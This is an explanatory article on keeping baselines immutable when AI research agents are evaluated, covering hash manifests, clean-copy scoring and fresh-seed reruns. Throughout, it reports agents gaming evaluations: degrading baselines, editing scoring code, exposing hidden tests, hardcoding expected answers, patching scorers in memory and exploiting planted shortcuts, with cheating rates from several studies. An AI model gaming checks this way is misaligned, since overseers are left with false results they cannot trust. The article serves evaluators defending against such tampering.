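# Immutable baselines for AI research agents: computing the comparison where the agent cannot change it

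## How an agent can beat a baseline without improving anything

An AI research agent is a large language model with tools for writing code, running experiments and reading the results, often for hours without human intervention. Developers use these agents on machine-learning problems where progress can be measured, such as making a classifier more accurate, speeding up a program, or improving a training recipe to make better use of the same hardware. The agent's work counts as progress only if it scores better than an existing method, called the baseline. An immutable baseline is one the agent cannot change while it works. This matters because the agent may do its research in the same folder, on the same machine, as the baseline.

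The routine itself is simple. Andrej Karpathy's open-source project autoresearch runs a loop that *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes in a sentence: the agent proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it only if the score improves. The version that the agent finally submits is the candidate. A harness, the software that runs the task and collects the candidate, then computes the result:

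gain = score of candidate − score of baseline

When lower is better, as with error or running time, the two terms swap places. Some evaluators also divide the gain by the baseline's score to get a relative improvement. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports average relative improvements ranging from 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4 to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 scientific benchmarks with published baselines. Other AI agents audited those runs for misconduct and flagged none, so there is no reason to treat every gain as suspect. The baseline's score can be a recorded number, called a reference score, or the harness can run the baseline again. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) runs the baseline again with the same hardware, time budget and evaluator as the agent's version, so that only the source code differs.

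### A worked example

Suppose the baseline is an image classifier that labels 80% of the test images correctly, a score of 0.80. The agent submits a candidate that also scores 0.80, so the gain is zero. But the baseline's code is in the agent's working folder, and the harness will run it again at the end. If the agent edits that code so that the baseline scores only 0.70, the harness subtracts 0.70 from 0.80 and reports a gain of 0.10. The subtraction and the candidate's score are both correct, but the candidate is no more accurate than the original baseline.

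An agent can produce the same false gain by inflating the candidate's score. It can also leave both scores alone and change the code that subtracts them or the file that stores the result.

| What the agent falsifies | Baseline's score | Candidate's score | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The baseline | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| The candidate's score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
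| The comparison | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A degraded baseline is harder for a reviewer to detect than an inflated candidate. Rerunning an inflated candidate on fresh data will show a lower score, but rerunning the candidate in the table's second row gives 0.80 again, because the fault is in the baseline. A degraded baseline also makes the relative improvement slightly larger, because the gain is divided by the lowered baseline. The reported improvement is 14.3% (0.10 / 0.70), compared with 12.5% (0.10 / 0.80) for an inflated candidate.

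Researchers call all of this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way the task's designer did not intend. One kind is evaluator tampering, in which the agent changes the code or data that computes or reports the score. Another is leakage, in which held-out data or answers reach the agent or its training code.

None of these terms requires bad intent. An agent might rewrite a data-loading file to suit its own candidate and accidentally spoil the baseline, because both programs use that file. NIST, the US standards institute, says in a 2025 background page on cheating in evaluations that what matters for a measurement is whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or meant. That seems right for baselines too, because a gain of 0.10 that comes from such an edit is false whether the edit was accidental or deliberate.

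### Weak, broken and tampered baselines

A weak baseline can also make a candidate look better than it is, even when the agent hasn't interfered and the baseline runs as its makers intended. Baselines are usually weak because they received less effort than the candidate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison is biased if the new method gets extensive tuning while the baseline keeps its default settings, and that many apparent improvements shrink or vanish once someone tunes the baseline properly.

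*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) quantifies a related problem. It takes a deep learning method's reported gain over a trivial predictor and measures what share of that gain a simple method recovers. If the trivial predictor scored 0.50, the deep method 0.90 and the simple method 0.82, the share would be 0.32 / 0.40, or 80%, and most of the reported gain would not require deep learning. Across the tasks in that paper, a simple workflow built on a language model recovered much of the gain.

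A broken baseline does not run as its makers intended. It may have a bug or a missing file, or it may crash. If the harness mistakenly records a crash as a score of zero, the candidate is credited with a huge gain. A tampered baseline is one that the agent changed during its run.

Making the baseline immutable prevents only tampering, because only tampering makes the baseline that the harness scores differ from the one the evaluator supplied. A weak or broken baseline stays weak or broken when frozen, so those problems need different remedies.

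### Write access, read access and the trust boundary

Whether an agent can tamper with something depends on its permissions. Write access lets an agent change a file, process or record, so an agent with write access to the baseline can degrade it. Read access only lets an agent see the contents, but if those contents are the test answers, the agent can copy them into its candidate without changing any of the evaluator's files.

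Research agents are useful because they can run code, but NIST observes that this ability also opens up many unintended ways to complete a task. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a typical setting, in which the agent reads its task from a workspace, uses a command line and Python, and writes files that a harness then parses and scores.

An evaluation needs a trust boundary that separates everything the agent can change from everything the score depends on, apart from the candidate itself. The score becomes unreliable when the harness accepts something from the agent's side as if it came from the evaluator's. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a case in SWE-bench, a widely used test in which agents repair real software. The tests were sound, but the scorer accepted results produced inside a container whose contents the agent's submission could alter.

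*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) measures the same gap. Its agents may edit the training script, the evaluation script and the reference code for the metric. The experimenters compare the score produced in the workspace with a second score, which in the protected conditions comes from untouched code kept outside the workspace. If the two scores differ, something in the workspace has distorted the result.

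### What cheating does to a measurement

An evaluator who does not block such routes has to separate honest runs from dishonest ones afterwards, and the choice of how to count the dishonest ones can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself runs.

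GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated on the same harness. Some of its submissions included code that exposed a hidden test suite, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

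METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in each. The strict rule is not neutral either, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and from the long-term trend.

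These exploits used read access, so a protected baseline would not have stopped them. But they show that if an agent cheats through an open boundary, no scoring rule can recover the measurement an honest run would have given.

### Removing the option, or asking the agent not to use it

To make a baseline immutable, the evaluator keeps it and the comparison outside the agent's write access, so the agent cannot change either. The agent can still run, take apart or even break a working copy of the baseline, but the official score comes from a separate copy. A trusted harness is one whose code, inputs and outputs the agent cannot change. With a trusted harness, the evaluator no longer needs to work out whether an edit to the baseline was malicious, careless or well meant. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* takes a similar approach to its own research loop, addressing the gaming of scores "structurally,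 not at the prompt level".

An easy approach is to leave the files where they are and tell the agent in the prompt not to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using three prediction problems built from synthetic tables. Each problem has a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but doesn't help on a second test set that the agent never sees.

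In one problem the rows come in groups, like several records from the same user, and the target value has the form

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x stands for a row's 50 features and b is an offset that belongs to the group and has no connection with the features. An honest model learns βᵀx. An agent that averages the known targets of each group picks up b as well, which works only as long as the same groups appear in the test set. The hidden set contains new groups. Another problem plants near-copies of the test rows in the training data, with identical targets. In the remaining one the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can be expected to beat 50% accuracy.

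Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, edited a solution file, scored it with a read-only evaluator and tried again until their time ran out. Each agent attempted each problem at three sizes, ten times with a plain request to optimise the score and ten times with an added validity rule. Under that rule, a gain did not count if it appeared to depend on leakage, duplication, overlap between groups or a similar shortcut, and the agent was supposed to discard such work and report the problem.

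Two language models judged the runs and classed 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, which could be chance. When an agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, its write-up often changed but its solution did not. Explicit admissions that the method was invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5% of these cases. Prasad and colleagues also had agents label each experiment as valid or invalid while logging it. Among runs that logged anything, this made no visible difference (56.3% against 55.6%).

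The 60.2% needs careful interpretation because the plain prompt forbade agents to use the test labels but did not forbid averaging over groups in the training data, which an analyst might do in good faith. The judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that ended up on the shortcut. The 54.0% is more informative because the rule in that case explicitly named the shortcuts.

Instructions can still reduce cheating. In a small preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues removed four explicit prohibitions from the prompt of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents fine-tune a small language model. Four of the five runs without the prohibitions cheated, compared with none of the four runs with them. The researchers also cite METR's 2025 finding that prompts can lower the rate of cheating, but only in narrow settings.

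Results for newer models are also mixed. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found overall cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" could lower the rates substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

Small changes of wording can also undo a prohibition. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), every agent was told not to write code that merely satisfied a faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did it anyway, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round. The experimenters traced the gap to one line in the team prompt, which told agents that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When they gave that line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

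Better training might reduce cheating where prompting has not, but even an agent that rarely cheats is a risk in a research loop, which makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rate of 0.8% would be reassuring for a single run, but if it applied independently to each of 200 attempts, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 80%, and the loop would be likely to select a cheat that worked.

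Write protection does not depend on that rate, but it has limits. In BaitBench, the evaluator was read-only in every run, yet the planted shortcuts still worked because they used data that the agents were allowed to read.

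## Choosing the baseline and fixing everything its score depends on

Freezing a weak baseline can make later candidates look much better than they would against a strong one, as the pruning task in *AI4AI-Bench* shows. Pruning shrinks a trained model by removing some of its weights, and the recipe in the task's repository leaves a language model with a perplexity of 53.4. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Of 29 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning effort, 27 beat that score, and the best reached 13.0. On another *AI4AI-Bench* task, which fine-tunes a coding model, only two of the 29 beat the repository's recipe.

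This doesn't necessarily mean that agents are better at pruning than at fine-tuning. The shipped pruning recipe removes weights once and stops. One submission that lowered the perplexity to just over 13 changed the pruning rule and also retrained the pruned model in two stages. Both programs could run for up to twelve hours, but the baseline does no training and didn't need the time. Much of the submission's improvement over the shipped code may therefore come from the retraining. A baseline that pruned and then retrained would have been a fairer test of the new pruning rule.

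### Tuning the baseline before the agent starts

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an untuned baseline can exaggerate an agent's success in Karpathy's autoresearch, where the agent edits the training code of a small language model. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Karpathy's default settings score about 0.991. A Claude Opus 4.6 agent that edited the code for 24 hours lowered this to 0.9770, averaged over three random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices). But TPE, a standard tuning algorithm, reached 0.9768 in the same 24 hours by adjusting 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the depth of the model.

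| Baseline | Baseline's score | Agent's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.991 | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
| Settings after 24 hours of TPE | 0.9768 | 0.9770 | −0.0002 |

Each method's results varied by 0.002 to 0.003 between seeds, so the gain over the tuned baseline is effectively zero. The agent's work still had some value because, unlike TPE, the agent didn't need people to choose a range for each setting. But someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the agent had found something ordinary tuning could not.

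*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and stating the tuning budget. Its sample statement reports 30 validation runs for every algorithm, followed by final tests on five held-out seeds. When an agent develops the new method, the baseline's tuning budget has to be comparable to the compute used in all the experiments that led to the candidate, because the agent was tuning throughout. That budget can be large. The agents in *Automating ML for Science* had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours, to improve on published models that take between one minute and 4.5 hours per training run on a single H200.

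Agents spend much of their effort on changes that a tuning algorithm could also make. *Automating ML for Science* analysed the methods of three agents, and hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings like those above) was the most common kind of change for all three. In *AI4AI-Bench*, 141 of the 263 submissions that changed anything left the learning method alone and altered things like the length of training or which saved model to keep.

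Counting changes doesn't show how much each one contributed, though, and some gains probably require more than tuning. On a benchmark of Mars images, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score for detecting cones from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the published detector with another existing one. Tuning the original detector might never have raised the score that far. But an evaluator who had tried several existing detectors first would have started from a higher baseline.

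The baseline also has to be a faithful copy of the method it represents. The safest source is the method's own repository, but even that may not run as published. *Automating ML for Science* accepted a task only if the team could reproduce the original paper's headline result within a set tolerance. Three benchmarks needed a training pipeline that the original release did not include, two needed a validation set split from the training data, and another two needed changes to make their data handling or splits consistent. Two reviewers then checked each task independently.

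The harness's owner should choose the baseline and fix everything its score depends on before the agent starts. An evaluator who picks the baseline after seeing the candidate can pick one that the candidate happens to beat, even unintentionally. Leaving the job to the agent is no better. In *ResearchGym*, a benchmark built from published AI papers, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found that agents often committed to a method without first replicating the baseline.

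### What has to stay fixed

A baseline's score depends on much more than its source code. Anyone who wants to reproduce the score needs to record and fix each of the following.

| What to fix | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| Code | A change to the training code makes a different method, and a change to the scoring code makes a different measurement. |
| Weights | A program that starts from a better trained model can win without a better method. |
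| Data split | Some test examples are harder than others, and a test example that moves into the training set takes its answer with it. |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, scaling or filtering changes what the model receives, even when the files are identical. |
| Random seeds | Seeds set the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. |
| Library versions | An update can change default settings, numerical results and speed. |
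| Compiler settings | These affect speed and can reorder calculations, which changes how they round. |
| Hardware | Chips differ in speed, memory and rounding. |
| Time and compute budget | Longer training and more attempts usually improve the score. |

A difference in library versions can account for an entire apparent improvement. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce a series of human records for training a small language model quickly. They left out one record because its whole speed-up came from upgrading PyTorch, the library that runs the training. An agent that made the same upgrade while the baseline kept the old version would appear to have found a faster training method.

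Hardware can affect accuracy as well as speed. Each autoresearch trial lasts five minutes, so a faster chip gets through more training in that time and reaches a better score with the same code. Ferreira and colleagues used a newer GPU with more memory than Karpathy's. They capped training memory at 80 GB for every method, comparable to the memory on his, and measured the default settings and all their alternatives on the same kind of machine.

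An evaluator can fix the evaluation and still let the agent change other parts of the system. In *AI4AI-Bench*, the agent may rewrite the training loop, the data pipeline and the optimiser, but only the candidate's source code leaves the agent's environment. The harness then trains the candidate from scratch, without any weights the agent trained. If preprocessing is part of what the agent is meant to improve, the evaluator can fix it for the baseline and let the candidate use its own, as long as both are tested on the same examples.

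Fixing one random seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make the result typical, because that seed may be a lucky one. An agent that knows the seed can also keep whichever candidate happens to do well on it. It's better to fix a list of seeds for the baseline and keep the seeds for the candidate's official runs secret until after the handoff. The evaluator can then record a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, for each file the baseline's score depends on, and use it to check later that nothing has changed.

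### Storing the baseline's score or running it again

The evaluator can take the baseline's score from the original paper, measure it once and store it, or rerun the baseline alongside each candidate.

| Baseline's score | Cost | Drift | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the paper | None | Hardware, libraries and data handling may already differ from the paper's. | Unknown unless the paper reports the spread between runs |
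| From the evaluator's own runs, then stored | A few runs, once | Grows as the evaluator's machines and software change | The same error enters every comparison. |
| From a new run beside each candidate | One extra run per candidate | None, if both programs run under the same conditions | Each comparison has its own error. |

The main argument against rerunning the baseline for every candidate is the compute it takes. Eight of the ten *AI4AI-Bench* tasks involve training for up to twelve hours on one GPU. Running the baseline once for each of those eight takes at most 96 GPU-hours, but rerunning it for each of the 29 configurations would take up to 2,784. The benchmark instead runs the shipped code once per task under the candidates' conditions and compares every configuration with that score. Zhao and colleagues similarly reran each human record once on the hardware that the agents' solutions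 would use. They reproduced the original times almost exactly, but they couldn't have known that without the reruns.

Random variation between runs can make a stored baseline score wrong. Suppose that a baseline averages 80 points and its score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the evaluator stores a single run that happened to score 79.5, every later candidate's gain is overstated by half a point. Storing the average of ten runs reduces the typical error to about 0.16 points. Rerunning the baseline once per candidate avoids a lasting error, but each measured gain then includes the noise of two runs. If the runs are independent and equally noisy, the gain has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

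For most accuracy scores, a sensible compromise is to store the baseline's average over several runs on the evaluator's own hardware, repeat a few of those runs after any update, and rerun the baseline in full when a candidate seems to beat it. Running times vary with the load on the machine, so when they are the score, the baseline usually needs to be rerun alongside the candidate.

### How the best of many equal runs beats the baseline

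An agent that tries many versions and submits the best has an advantage over a baseline even if none of its versions is any better. If N equally good runs have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

μ + σ × κ(N)

where κ(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 runs κ is about 1.87, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 the best run should score about 0.93 points above the average. If the frozen baseline sits exactly at the average, the harness reports a gain of 0.93 with no real improvement. The effect grows slowly, from 0.51 points for the best of four runs to 1.25 for the best of 100.

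Rerunning the baseline can make this worse. If the harness runs the baseline once beside each of the 20 candidates and the agent keeps the largest gain, the agent selects for unlucky baseline runs as well as lucky candidate runs, and the expected false gain rises to about 1.32 points. Comparing every candidate with a single stored baseline run is also unreliable. If the baseline and the 20 candidates are equally good, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the chance that at least one candidate beats the baseline is 20 in 21, or about 95%.

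In practice candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that isn't. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation s and the measurement noise has a standard deviation e, then on fresh test data the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ(N), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

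The share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences is h². If there are no real differences, h² is zero and the formula gives the earlier 0.93. If s and e are both 0.5, the top scorer of 20 candidates will score 1.32 points above the average candidate but will really be only 0.66 points better.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in loops where Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The noise in these loops came mainly from having few test questions. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Real improvements were also scarce, which makes it more likely that a rewrite was kept because of luck. After the first rewrite of a very simple instruction, only 4% to 39% of proposals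 were better than the version they would replace.

A similar drop appears when the noise comes from seeds. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used two search methods to design extra rewards for reinforcement learning and scored each design on three seeds per task. The best design from CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, scored 0.707, against 0.610 for the best from random search. On ten fresh seeds per task, all three CMA-ES finalists fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, while all three random-search finalists rose, and random search finished ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. Selection probably explains some of the fall, but it can't explain the rise. The paper notes that the new seeds may simply have differed from the old ones.

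In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), research agents developed a program that plays Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to select it but lost 0.7 points on unseen seeds. The project added a check to its loop in response.

Automated research systems can also make this kind of selection by themselves. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how two such systems choose among finished experiments. Agent Laboratory picked the run with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time, but only 43.5% after the experimenters manipulated the results. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. The paper concludes that the systems were choosing runs that looked good on the test set, which should play no part in the choice.

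### Rerunning the winner on fresh seeds

The simplest remedy is for the harness to rerun the chosen candidate on seeds that weren't used to choose it. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so in the example of 20 equal runs the expected gain drops from 0.93 to zero.

The fresh result still needs a margin for noise. If the baseline has m runs with standard deviation σ_b, and the candidate has n fresh runs with standard deviation σ_c, the standard error of the gain is

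√(σ_b² / m + σ_c² / n)

With five runs each of the baseline and the candidate, and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is about 0.32 points. An evaluator who requires a gain of two standard errors would reject any gain below 0.63 points, and a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would pass roughly one time in 40. These figures assume the standard deviation is accurate, but an estimate from five seeds is typically off by about a third. More baseline runs improve the estimate, and the evaluator can do them once, in advance.

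*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds these steps into a research loop for aerospace control problems. The loop first runs a fixed baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. It then quickly tests each new version on a single seed, and reruns the best version on new seeds before counting it as an improvement. The gain has to exceed the noise by a set margin, and the solution has to be feasible on every seed. To save compute, the loop adds another seed only if the result from the first new one is inconclusive.

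The loop discards a rerun if its best training loss is more than twice that of the original run, in case other programs on the machine slowed it down. But a method that sometimes fails to train would also produce high losses, and discarding those runs would make it look more reliable than it is. Applying the same rule to the baseline and reporting how many runs it removed would help.

Publishing the spread also lets readers judge close results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ranks its starting agent above six others on a benchmark of 18 machine-learning tasks, but reports that the margins between the leading agents are small compared with the standard error across three seeds.

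Fresh seeds don't correct for selection on a small set of test questions. That requires new questions. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The rerun also has to be final, because an agent that can see the result and resubmit until something passes is selecting on the fresh seeds too.

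A rerun also tests a particular program, not the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs from each fixed description of a machine-learning idea, then selected among them by average score. The selected programs beat fresh implementations of the same ideas by 0.38 and 0.45 accuracy points in two settings, though the intervals ran from almost zero to about one point. The distinction between program and idea matters if the claim is that the agent discovered a better method, but not to someone who only wants to use the program.

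### ResearchGym's published baselines

ResearchGym puts many of these precautions into practice. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five of 1,387 papers from major 2025 conferences, on topics including continual learning and explaining time-series predictions. For each paper, they kept the datasets, evaluation code and existing baselines, pinned the software environment, and removed the paper's own method. As a check, they put the method back and got scores close to the published ones. The agent's task was to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline provided.

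An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5% on the time-series task. On the continual-learning task, its accuracy averaged 30.75% with a standard deviation of 37.39 points, and its best run reached 80.42%, compared with the baseline's 86.75%. Giving the agent a description of the missing method didn't help much. On two tasks it implemented the method successfully and still finished below the baseline.

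The one success depends on how the benchmark combines its metrics. The time-series task has two, and the agent's winning run beat the baseline by about 31% on one (0.589 against 0.448) and fell short by about 8% on the other (0.525 against 0.573). Averaging the two changes gives the reported 11.5%. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the gain on the first metric, because the paper that supplied the baseline reports a standard deviation of only 0.013. But an evaluator who used only the second metric would have counted no successes in 15. The choice of metrics, and of how to combine them, should also be fixed before the agent starts.

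The baseline scores are stored numbers from the source papers, where the aim was to beat those baselines, so they may not have been fully tuned. ResearchGym therefore doesn't show how the agent would have compared with baselines given the same tuning budget as the agent. The low success rate is weak evidence about newer agents. In *Automating ML for Science*, which used later models and far more computing power, at least one agent improved on the published best in all 20 benchmarks.

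## Hash checks and scoring from clean copies

An evaluator who has fixed the baseline still needs to know whether the agent changed it during the run. Comparing the files' hashes is quicker than rereading the files, since a baseline can have hundreds of them and several gigabytes of weights. The same contents always give the same hash, and according to NIST, whose standard defines the widely used SHA-256 hash function, any change to the contents will very probably give a different one.

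The check has five steps:

1. The evaluator lists every file that the comparison depends on in a file called a manifest.
2. A program hashes each of these files and writes the hash beside the file's name.
3. The program then hashes the manifest, which gives one short string for the whole set.
4. The evaluator stores the manifest and its hash where the agent has no write access.
5. After the agent finishes, and before any scoring, the program hashes every file again and compares the results with the stored ones.

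Archives use much the same design to detect damaged files. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) describes a format used by the Library of Congress, among others. The manifest must list every content file exactly once, and an optional second manifest holds the hash of the first. A package is valid only if every listed file is present and every hash matches. A research harness needs the same strictness, so its check should fail closed, which means treating a missing or unreadable file as a failure.

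A manifest can also help outsiders check that the evaluator didn't change the comparison after seeing the results. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) records each file's path, role, size and SHA-256 hash, together with the platform and every library version. Each new manifest identifies the one it replaces, so a later change leaves a trace. The paper warns that this works only if the freeze is "verified, not asserted". A hash also doesn't show when it was made, so the evaluator has to publish it, or give it to someone else, before the run.

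*PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that work on genome design, locks 120 files of analysis plans in this way. Its script found that 116 still matched their stored hashes. The other four belonged to an early plan that the project had replaced. One plan set out in advance how to decide whether a new model beat its baseline across several families. The model failed, and the project's list of claims records this beside the plan's hash. Without the frozen plan, the project could more easily have looked for a baseline that the model did beat.

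### One changed line

A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters and is impractical to compute by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. Suppose that a baseline's settings file has three lines: epochs = 30, batch = 64 and seed = 7. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The toy hash h starts at zero and takes in each number x in turn:

h ← (31 × h + x) mod 1000

"Mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits. The first line gives 30, the second gives 31 × 30 + 64 = 994, and the third gives 31 × 994 + 7 = 30,821, so the file's hash is 821.

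If the agent changes the first line to epochs = 3, which leaves the baseline badly undertrained, the same steps give 3, 157 and 4,874, and the hash becomes 874. If the manifest also lists a scoring script with the hash 405, applying the formula to the two file hashes gives a hash for the manifest.

| Item | Hash before the run | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | 821 | 874 |
| Scoring script | 405 | 405 |
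| Manifest | 856 | 499 |

The evaluator could detect the edit by storing only the number 856. The full manifest is still worth keeping because it shows which file changed.

The toy hash is easy to forge because it has only 1,000 possible values. If the agent keeps epochs = 3 and changes the seed to 954, the file's hash is 821 again. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, and NIST describes it as computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. BagIt still allows the older MD5 and SHA-1 for compatibility, but researchers have produced different files that share a hash under each, so a new harness has no good reason to use either.

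### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash check detects a change to the baseline but doesn't undo it, so a mismatch leaves the evaluator without a valid comparison. Discarding the run wastes compute and can distort the results if agents tamper more often on some tasks than on others. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative tasks.

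The evaluator also can't tell from a mismatch whether the change mattered. An extra blank line changes the hash just as a rewritten metric does. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), which studies whether a deployed AI agent is still built from the components its owner declared, avoids some false alarms by putting each component's description into a standard format before hashing it. It then compares the expected manifest with the observed one, and the check passes only if

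h(expected component) = h(observed component)

for every component. The paper keeps this check separate from tests of the agent's output, because the output may look fine after someone has swapped a component. The same is true of a baseline. If its score varies by half a point between seeds, an edit that costs it 0.2 points will probably go unnoticed in a single rerun, but the hash will change.

The stored hashes need protection too. If the agent can write to both the baseline and the manifest, it can change a file and enter the new hash as the expected one. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that BagIt can detect corrupted data with high confidence but "is not designed to be secure against active attacks". Storing the manifest where the agent cannot write to it prevents this tampering. Alternatively, the evaluator can digitally sign the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can verify the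 signature. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* mentions signed records as a stronger substitute for its plain hashes. The program that makes the comparison also has to be trustworthy. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks the hash of its grading program against the released version.

A hash comparison covers only the files in the manifest. An agent can leave those files untouched and still affect the score through an unlisted library, or by adding a file that the scoring software loads automatically, such as the test-configuration file that a submission could add in SWE-bench. BagIt's rule that the manifest must include every content file is safer, because a checker can treat any extra file as an error. That rule is harder to apply to a whole machine, where caches and logs change constantly. *sudo L7* partly addresses this by separately recording suspicious signs, including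 altered system packages and a results file that exists before grading.

A process that the agent left running could also change a file after the hash check but before the scoring program reads it. *RecreationWorld* (2026) has agents rebuild existing software by studying how it behaves. At the handoff, the declared step where the candidate leaves the agent's control, the harness ends all the agent's processes and freezes the candidate's files to prevent such changes. If an isolation check fails, it declares the run invalid and doesn't count it against the model.

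The operating system can close the same gap by checking the file whenever a program reads it. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a feature that makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree for it. The system hashes each block of the file, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one hash covers the whole file. To verify one block, it needs only the hashes on the path from that block to the top. The tree for a file of about a million blocks has roughly 20 levels if it combines hashes in pairs, so reading part of a large weights file doesn't require hashing all of it. An agent that can write to the folder might still put a different file under the same name, so the harness also has to check the top hash of the file it opens.

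These protections don't help if the scoring code changes only in memory. When the candidate and the scoring code run in the same process, the candidate can replace a scoring function while leaving the file on disk unchanged. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models altered evaluation software in this way.

A matching hash is also no evidence that the candidate is honest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents an environment where they could edit the test files or write a program that stored the expected answers. Checking for edited test files can catch the first but not the second, so the researchers also used held-out tests and language-model judges. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added little. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking.

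BaitBench's read-only evaluator would also have passed a hash check in every run, but the judges classified 82.5% of runs on the problem with grouped rows as reward hacking.

### Computing the official score from a clean copy

If the evaluator has a clean copy of the baseline and scoring code outside the agent's environment, it does not need to rely on the agent's copy. The harness takes only the candidate from the workspace and scores it with the clean scoring code. It runs the clean baseline if the comparison requires a new run, then computes the gain from the candidate and baseline scores.

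In the earlier classifier example, the agent degraded the baseline to produce a false gain of 0.10. A hash check would have stopped the comparison. With a clean copy, the harness would have scored the original baseline at 0.80 and reported a gain of zero, even if the evaluator never noticed the agent's edit.

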